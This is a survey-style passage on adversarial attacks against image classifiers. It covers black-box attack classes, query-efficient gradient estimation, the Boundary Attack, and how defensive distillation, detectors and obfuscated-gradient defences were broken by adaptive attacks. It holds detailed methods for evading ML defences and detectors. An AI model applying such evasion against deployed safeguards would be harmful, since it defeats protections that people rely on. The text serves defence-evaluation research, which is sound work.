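The usual division of black-box attacks by what the target returns comes from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017). They sorted all attacks into four classes by the information the attacker uses. They preferred this to older labels such as "oracle attack", which leaves unclear whether the oracle returns probabilities or only a label. They also named a simple defence for three of the classes.

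| Class | What the attacker needs | Simple defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's gradients | Mask the gradients, for example by adding steps that have none |
| Score-based | The probabilities or logits that the model returns | Add randomness, so that small differences in score become unreliable |
| Transfer-based | Data like the target's training data, to train a substitute | Train the target on adversarial examples from several substitutes |
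| Decision-based | The final label | None named |

Brendel and colleagues argued that if a defence can block an attack this easily, the attack's failure does not show that the model is robust. They expected decision-based attacks to be harder to block. They also thought these attacks were more realistic, because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure a gradient instead of calculating it. The attacker makes one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the results. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small number and eᵢ is an image in which only pixel value i is 1 and the rest are 0, the gradient for that value is approximately

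gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Suppose f is the probability of the correct label and h is 0.01. The network returns 0.7996 for the brighter image and 0.8004 for the darker one, so the estimate is (0.7996 − 0.8004) / 0.02 = −0.04. Brightening the pixel by 0.1 should therefore lower the probability by only about 0.004, but the attacker can add up thousands of these small effects.

Estimating one gradient this way takes two queries per pixel value, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 values, so one gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

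Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) made this practical for the Carlini–Wagner attack in *ZOO*, short for "zeroth order optimization", which means optimising a function using only its values. Their attacker cannot see logits, so they used the logarithms of the probabilities instead. One class often has nearly all the probability, and without the logarithm the others would have little effect. They updated only 128 pixel values at each step, which takes 256 queries. For ImageNet, they searched for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which cut the number of unknowns to 3,072.

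The table compares ZOO's success rates with those of the white-box original and of two attacks through a substitute model.

| | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

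ZOO's perturbations were also almost as short as the white-box ones, with an average length of 1.50 against 1.48 for untargeted attacks on MNIST. But Chen and colleagues compared the attacks by success, distortion and running time, not by number of queries. A single ZOO run on MNIST could last 3,000 steps, or 768,000 queries, and the attack could repeat the run up to nine times for each image. The substitute's training set started with 150 images and grew over five rounds, which took at most 4,800 queries. After that, the attacker could make any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

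On ImageNet, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs within 1,500 steps, or at most 384,000 queries per photograph, which is fewer than it would take to estimate one full gradient. The perturbations were about three times as long as those of the white-box attack. The only evidence that ZOO can carry out targeted attacks on ImageNet is one photograph of a bagel, which the network labeled "grand piano" after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries.

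### Limited queries, partial scores and labels only

ZOO assumes that the attacker sees a probability for every class and can query without limit. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) studied three more restrictive settings:

- In the query-limited setting, the attacker still sees every probability but can make only so many queries, perhaps because each one costs money.
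- In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores for only the top few classes. Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, works this way.
- In the label-only setting, the attacker sees the top few labels in order but no scores, as in an app that tags photographs.

To save queries, they changed the whole image at once with random noise instead of testing one pixel value at a time. If P(x) is the probability of the target label, u₁ to uₙ are patterns of Gaussian noise and σ is a small scale factor, the estimate is

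∇P(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

The estimate adds the patterns that raise the probability and subtracts those that lower it. A few dozen patterns give only a rough gradient for 268,203 values, but this is often enough because attacks such as the fast gradient sign method use only the sign of each component. Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate in projected gradient descent.

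This does not work directly with partial information, because the target label is usually missing from the list for the original image. The attacker instead starts with a photograph of the target class and alternates between two steps. The first moves the photograph as close to the original as possible while keeping the target label on the list, and the second raises the target's score again.

An attacker who sees only labels needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues made 50 copies of the current image, each with different random noise, and recorded how highly the target label ranked on average. Noise changes the label more often when the image is near the edge of the target class than when it is well inside. The average therefore changes gradually, and the attacker can estimate its gradient.

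They tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with random target labels, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. In the partial-information and label-only tests, the attacker saw only the top class. The last column estimates the cost of the median number of queries from the price they quoted for Clarifai, at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. It applies that price to every query, including the first 2,500.

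| Setting | Images | Success rate | Median queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Partial information | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The attack still worked when scores were hidden, but it needed about four times as many queries when only the top score was visible and more than 200 times as many when no scores were. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their method needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO, which minimises L2 distance instead of working within an L-infinity budget.

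They also made Google Cloud Vision label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%. They did not know the full list of labels, and the service's scores were not probabilities. The demonstration used one image and a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice that of the main experiments.

### The Boundary Attack

Most earlier attacks started from the original image and changed it until the label changed. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original:

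1. For an untargeted attack, generate random pixels until the model gives the result a label other than the original's. For a targeted attack, start from any image that the model assigns to the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. If the label is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
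5. Adjust the sizes of both steps and repeat until the steps towards the original shrink to almost nothing.

At a small enough scale, the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat, so about half of all random sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the step is too large and the attack reduces it. If half or more do, the attack increases it. The attack also shortens the step towards the original when that step fails too often and lengthens it when it succeeds easily.

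Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three white-box attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They reported the median squared change per pixel value. The table gives the square roots of their figures for untargeted attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.205 | 0.0050 | 0.00100 |
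| DeepFool | 0.066 | 0.0024 | 0.00027 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.047 | 0.0027 | 0.00047 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.060 | 0.0024 | 0.00032 |

The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, matched or nearly matched the best white-box attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In targeted attacks, its perturbations were between 5% and 32% larger than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The ImageNet changes are less than a tenth of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary file would erase most of them. Their size measures how close the decision boundary is, but an attacker would need larger changes.

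The Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran the network 16,000 times and calculated 16,000 gradients, while DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradients. The Boundary Attack uses many of its queries to make the last small reductions in the perturbation. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, although the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

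The attack also worked on networks protected by defensive distillation, which masks gradients and so defeated the fast gradient sign method. Its perturbations were 8% larger than those for an unprotected network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10.

Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises more than 500 brands and one that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns a name and a confidence score, but they gave the attack only the name. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most were far larger, with a typical change of roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels per pixel, and some left slightly noticeable noise. They showed five images for each model and gave no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on a hosted model but not how reliably. They released the attack in Foolbox, a library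 that adopted their classes of attack.

### Queries as a measure of cost

Lowd and Meek had already counted a spammer's queries in 2005. With score-based and decision-based attacks, the number of queries became a standard measure for attacks on deep networks too, and later researchers worked to reduce it.

One way to do so is to get more information out of each label. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, introduced qFool, which starts at a point on the boundary and adds many small random perturbations ηᵢ. It sets zᵢ to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is still the original one. The sum

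Σ zᵢ·ηᵢ

then points approximately straight across the boundary, because the sideways parts of the perturbations tend to cancel out. The attacker searches from the original image in that direction. The attacker can also send these queries in parallel, whereas each step of the Boundary Attack depends on the one before.

By 2021, a decision-based attack called SurFree needed 500 queries or fewer, according to Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2021) in *Back in Black*. Attacks that use the model's scores still need fewer queries. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) report in *Random Logit Scaling* that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands. Their main example of an attack that needs few queries is the Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the correct label's score relative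 to the others, without estimating a gradient.

Query counts are comparable only if the attacks have the same goal, norm and perturbation limit. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to find the smallest untargeted perturbation it could, while Ilyas and colleagues used 2.7 million to produce a chosen label within a fixed perturbation limit. Query counts also leave out computation on the attacker's own machine, which is most of the work in a transfer attack.

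A large number of queries can also expose the attacker. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* named no simple defence against such attacks, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that they often send up to tens of thousands of very similar images, a pattern that a detector can look for if it stores earlier queries.

### Where the classes overlap

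Three of the four classes, "gradient-based", "score-based" and "decision-based", are defined by what the attacker gets from the target, while "transfer-based" is defined by the attacker's method, which is to attack a different model first. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack therefore fits both the transfer-based and the decision-based class.

Brendel and colleagues reserved "decision-based" for direct attacks and called Papernot and colleagues' method a variant of transfer, adding that nobody had shown it to work on datasets as varied as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They placed Biggio and colleagues' 2013 substitute attack on PDF detectors between decision-based and transfer attacks, because it also needed data from the right distribution.

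Later papers classified transfer attacks differently. The qFool paper defines a transfer-based attack as one that trains a substitute on the target's predictions. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) drops the transfer class and treats transfer as a kind of decision-based attack. This grouping suits Papernot and colleagues' method better than the ensemble attack of Liu, Chen and colleagues, which needs no labels from the target before it submits the finished image.

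Mahmood and colleagues kept transfer attacks separate and defined a decision-based attack as one that uses neither scores nor a substitute model. They added a "non-traditional" class for attacks that change a few pixels, paste in a patch or recolour the image. Because this class is defined by the type of change rather than by access to the model, an attack could be both non-traditional and decision-based. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency, lists score-based and decision-based attacks as the two main black-box classes and covers transfer separately.

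Separating the two questions removes most of the confusion. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) first divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, then divides the label-only attacks by whether they use a substitute model. Under this scheme, an attack like that of Papernot and colleagues is label-only and substitute-assisted.

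### Classifying the attacker instead of the method

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, went further and classified 164 black-box attacks by four properties of the attacker's situation:

- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image
- whether the target returns one label, scores for the top few classes or scores for all of them
- how closely the attacker's own data matches the target's training data
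- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model

They treated methods separately and used "hybrid" for attacks that combine a substitute with queries. They did not make the number of queries a separate axis, although they noted that prices and rate limits may restrict it. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) makes it one, describing a query-based attacker by a query budget and by how much detail the model returns.

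Classifying attacks by the four properties exposes gaps that the older classes hide. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, yet Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for that case, the partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues. They adapted the Square Attack to this setting, and with up to 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, it did much better than the existing attack. But SignFlip, which ignores scores, mostly beat it. More information should never hurt an attacker, so the result reflects how little work had gone into attacks for this setting. It also means that the strength of a class's existing attacks can't be judged from its place on the scale from gradients to labels.

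Researchers still use the older classes because they help predict which defences can work. Dashtbani and colleagues designed their 2026 defence against score-based attacks alone. It multiplies all the logits by a random positive number before calculating the probabilities. If two classes have logits of 2 and 1, the first normally gets a probability of 73%, but multiplying both logits by 0.5 makes it 62% and multiplying them by 3 makes it 95%. These random changes hide the small differences that a score-based attacker needs to measure. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the defence does not change the model's accuracy and, as Dashtbani and colleagues point out, has no effect on decision-based attacks.

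## Whether the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knows that a model randomly scales its logits can ignore the scores and use a decision-based attack. The success of a defence can therefore depend on whether the attacker knows about it, which is separate from how much the attacker knows about the model. Researchers learned to distinguish the two largely because of defensive distillation, which seemed to stop nearly all attacks in 2015 but failed the following year.

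### Defensive distillation

Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same design. Their method divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

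F_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The training goes as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

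Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to discourage overconfidence and make the second network less sensitive to small changes. They tested the defence with the saliency-map attack, which could change up to 112 input values per image. At a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

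The gradients had almost disappeared. Their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues explained this with a formula for how the probability of class i changes with pixel x_j:

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · Σ F_l · (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j)

The factor 1/T makes the gradient smaller as the temperature T rises, if the logits stay the same. They argued that the network would remain insensitive after T returned to 1 because its weights would not change, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

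### Why the gradients vanished

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out that a network trained at a temperature T of 100 can make its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels out the division by T. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When T is set back to 1, these larger logits are no longer scaled down, so the softmax function gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1.

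Suppose the logits of two classes differ by 500. At a temperature of 100, the losing class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. At a temperature of 1, it gets about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero. Changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary, which is where the two logits are equal.

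Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the logits by T again when calculating the attack's gradients. They also simplified how the saliency-map attack chooses pixels. On a distilled network, the modified attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack, which they had tuned for distilled networks, succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average.

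The original saliency-map attack still failed against distillation when it used the logits instead of the softmax output, because it treated every change in a logit as equally important. If brightening a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 but raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15, the attack may reject the pixel, even though the network would still have almost no chance of predicting the unlikely class. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences.

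Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with their stronger method, which compares the target label's logit only with the highest of the other logits. It succeeded on every image under all three norms. Distillation did make the attacker's task somewhat harder, since the average L2 perturbation for random target labels rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

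Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the perturbation their own attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The original experiments had measured a weakness of the saliency-map attack. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

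When Papernot and colleagues tested distillation as a defence in 2015, they gave the attacker the network's parameters, so the test was white-box, but the attack did not take distillation into account. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence is in place, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

### Gradient masking

In their 2016 work on substitute models, Papernot and colleagues used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients. The model stays vulnerable, but the attacker can no longer use its gradients to find its errors. Some masking defences, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, have no gradient, while others have one too small to use. Brendel and colleagues give the example of the saturated sigmoid network, which is trained in a way that pushes its units towards the flat ends of their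 activation function.

A model with a single input x is enough to show the problem. Suppose the model chooses label B when x is above 0.6 and label A otherwise, and gives B the probability

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.6)))

where k determines how abruptly the probability rises. The attacker starts at x = 0.5, which the model correctly labels A, and can change x by at most 0.2. With k = 10, the gradient at 0.5 is about 2. It is positive, so the fast gradient sign method increases x to 0.7 and the model outputs B.

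With k = 2,000, the probability of B at 0.5 is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer rounds it and its gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow and leaves x at 0.5. The curve is now flat around the data point, but the boundary has not moved, so the model still outputs B at 0.7.

A substitute model gets past this defence because the attacker trains it on the target's labels, which still change at 0.6. If the substitute learns a gentler curve, its gradient at 0.5 is positive, and the attacker can follow it to 0.7, where the target also makes the mistake. Papernot and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed with the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every temperature with a substitute's. Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks with examples made on an ordinary network, if the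 ordinary network misclassified them with high confidence.

Adversarial training can mask gradients too. Papernot and colleagues trained MNIST networks on fast gradient sign examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15 or 0.3, then attacked them in both ways. The table gives the attack's success rate.

| Training budget | Attack budget | Using the network's own gradients | Using a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
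| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with the network's parameters should do at least as well as one without them. Against the networks trained at 0.15, the attacker without the parameters did better, which suggests that training had partly hidden the gradients. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training with larger perturbations gave real protection against the substitute attack, although they tested this only with one-step perturbations.

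*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that transfer attacks can evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's errors. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the inventors of defensive distillation, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and attributed this to gradient masking. They proposed a revised version, tested it with attacks transferred from both defended and undefended substitute models, and reported that it was less prone to gradient masking and less vulnerable to transfer attacks.

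### Ten detectors and three attackers

Because it was so hard to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, several research groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples for the undefended network and does not know that there is a detector.
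- The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool the network and the detector together.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

The perfect-knowledge attack needs a single function that covers both models. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and let Z_D(x) be the detector's output, which is positive when it flags an image. Against one detector, Carlini and Wagner added an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

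G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_F(x)_j

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. A detector output of 0.5 gives the extra class a score of 12, so the combined classifier chooses that class. If the output is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4 and the classifier chooses the ordinary class with the largest logit. The attacker then runs an ordinary targeted attack on this combined classifier. Any image to which it assigns the target label has also passed the detector.

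The table shows the results for four of the detectors. The last column compares the length of the perturbation with the length needed against the undefended network.

| Detector | Dataset | Zero-knowledge attack | Perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with an extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5% detected | Always succeeded, 10% longer |
| Second network that reads the first one's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Defeated the detector, 34% longer |
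| Comparison with the inner-layer outputs of training images | MNIST | Detected | Defeated the detector, 86% longer |
| Repeated runs with randomly switched-off units | MNIST | 75% detected | 98% succeeded, 80% longer |

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, often because the designers had tested them against weak attacks. The detector that reads inner layers, for example, caught 99% of examples from the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack, but did far worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

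Another detector looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, which are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. It worked on MNIST because the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and adversarial perturbations made some of them slightly brighter. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

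Attackers usually needed only limited knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half, trained a network with the extra class on each half and used one to attack the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% longer than in the same test on undefended networks.

The detector that was the hardest to evade runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first perfect-knowledge attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then searched for images that many randomly altered copies of the network would all assign the target label, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed perturbations about five times as long as usual, but still too small to see. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their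 first attack, they would have greatly overestimated this defence.

### Two meanings of "zero-knowledge"

Carlini and Wagner credited their three types of attacker to Biggio and colleagues' 2013 paper, but they changed what the attacker's knowledge was about. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker without exact knowledge of the model, whereas Carlini and Wagner use it for one who may know every parameter of the classifier and lacks only knowledge of the detector.

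"Oblivious" avoids this ambiguity. The attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the defence can vary independently, as these attacks show:

| | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the classifier's parameters** | Runs the ordinary saliency-map attack on a distilled network | Includes the detector in the function that the attack optimises |
| **Lacks the classifier's parameters** | Makes examples on an ordinary network and sends them to a distilled one | Trains another network with the same defence and attacks that |

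An attacker who doesn't know about a defence can still defeat it. For example, adversarial examples made for other networks can transfer to distilled ones. If a defence fails against such an attack, that is strong evidence against it, but withstanding the attack is only weak evidence in its favour.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, designers of defences commonly tested them with iterative white-box attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that these tests could still be misleading. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and found three causes, each of which needed a different attack.

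**Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues' answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the defended model as usual, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the step g returns an image similar to its input, the attacker can pretend that it changes nothing:

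∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The result is not the exact gradient, but it is usually good enough to guide the attack over many small steps.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that behave randomly, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random size may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradients over many random choices, a method called Expectation over Transformation. If t is a random transformation, this works because

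∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long calculation before classifying an image, such as a search for a similar but cleaner image. Passing a gradient back through many steps can make it extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step g does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z without differentiating g.

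Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Increasing the perturbation budget does not increase the success rate.

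None of these results should occur if the attack is working properly, because an attacker with more information or a larger budget can do anything that a weaker one can. The list does not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of these signs may still be masking gradients.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on the defences in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference on deep learning. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and used each paper's own norm and perturbation budget. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The table shows each defence's accuracy under attack as its designers reported it, where they gave a comparable figure, and its accuracy in the new tests.

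| Method | Gradient problem | Dataset | First reported | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also random | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
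| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The original experiments already showed some of the warning signs. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack to reduce the 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. The combined model had been trained against a weak attack.

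Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing by averaging over a sample of the possible sizes and positions, although the defence's designers had considered an attack on all of them "computationally impossible". This sampling attack produced the chosen label every time, even though Athalye and colleagues counted it as a success only if the model made the mistake in ten runs out of ten.

Defense-GAN was the one method that the attacks in "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) only partly defeated. It searches for the closest image that a generative network can produce and classifies that image instead of the original. The first attack used adversarial examples from among the generator's own images. A perfect search would have left these unchanged, but the actual search was imprecise and changed them enough to spoil the attack. A different attack, which used a smooth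 approximation of the search, succeeded 45% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully lower the accuracy claimed for either form of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version had already passed all the tests for masking, but it was hard to use on ImageNet. The claim for cascade adversarial training held partly because it was modest. That method kept about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, while Mądry and colleagues' method kept more than 70%.

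The designers of two methods responded privately to Athalye and colleagues. The designers of the input transformations said that their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how it rebuilt images from patches of clean ones. This claim assumes a weaker attacker, so it does not restore the original white-box result. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbours are spread around it, said that they had not intended it as a defence, although their paper had presented it as a detector that was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that the detector accepted 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples from an attacker who knew nothing about it.

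### Reactive and proactive defence

Security researchers had drawn a related distinction before these studies. Biggio and Roli describe reactive designers, who respond to attacks after they appear, and proactive designers, who simulate likely attacks, add countermeasures and repeat the process before releasing the system. Spam filtering was largely reactive. When spammers began putting text inside images in about 2005, defenders added software to read it, and spammers responded by covering the images with noise.

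Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker is proactive, because the designer asks how someone would attack the new system. Testing it only against existing attacks shows how well it would have worked in the past. But a defence can be proactive in its timing and still fail against an adaptive attacker. Biggio and Roli class gradient masking as proactive "security by obscurity", because the designer hides information before an attack. They also note that reacting quickly to real attacks is sometimes more convenient and effective than trying to predict them.

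Papernot and colleagues used the two words differently, calling a defence reactive if it detects adversarial examples and proactive if it makes the model more robust. All ten detectors in the 2017 study are reactive in this sense, even if a company installs one before anyone has attacked its system. Biggio and Roli, however, count methods that reject suspicious inputs as proactive.

### Adaptive attacks as the standard

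After breaking distillation in 2016, Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an existing attack fails, since the reason may be superficial. Their 2017 study also recommended that designers use a strong iterative attack, show that even an attacker who knows the defence fails, report false alarms, test on more than MNIST and release their code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors it tested had not released theirs.

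Athalye and colleagues added that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, and that only the threat model should limit it. If the designer changes the defence in response, the new version needs a new adaptive attack. They compared this final attack to a test set, which researchers should not use while still adjusting a model. They also objected to artificial limits on computation, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust.

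They recommended counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different 50 of 100 images. Reporting the attacks separately gives an accuracy of 50% for each, but an attacker who can try both would fool the classifier on all 100.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turned these recommendations into a checklist. Papernot, Brendel and Mądry were among the co-authors, so the group included people who had designed defences and people who had broken them. They advised designers to state a precise threat model, attack their own defence adaptively, check that the attacks have converged and look for the signs of masking. They also recommended attacks that do not use the model's gradients, including transfer attacks and attacks that use only the model's output labels.

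An adaptive attack has to suit the particular defence, so no checklist can specify it. Researchers still often skip adaptive attacks, and reviews from 2025 and 2026 found defences whose designers had tested them only against oblivious attackers.

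## Attack libraries and competitions

From 2016, software libraries offered existing attacks as ready-made functions, which partly explains why it was tempting to test a defence only against those attacks. A researcher could call the fast gradient sign method by name, choose a few settings and report the model's accuracy, without having to implement the method from its paper. Researchers then often gave the attack's name and settings instead of describing the attacker.

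### The first three libraries

CleverHans was a joint project of OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *cleverhans v0.1*, pointed out that a model may do well under attack either because it is robust or because the attack was badly implemented. A shared implementation makes results easier to compare. The first version had one attack, the fast gradient sign method, and one defence, adversarial training. The report also gave a sample wording for results, which stated the library's version, the attack ("fgsm"), its "eps" value (0.3) and the accuracy.

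*Foolbox v0.8.0* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) introduced a library from the University of Tübingen with 17 attacks in two groups. Eight were "gradient-based", including DeepFool and the saliency-map attack. Of the nine "blackbox" attacks, one searched for the pixels that most affected the model's probabilities, while others only added random noise, blurred the image or lowered its contrast.

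Foolbox separated the attack from the "criterion", which defines success. One of its five criteria was that the probability of the original class falls below a threshold, so users could still choose confidence reduction as a goal, although most papers had dropped it.

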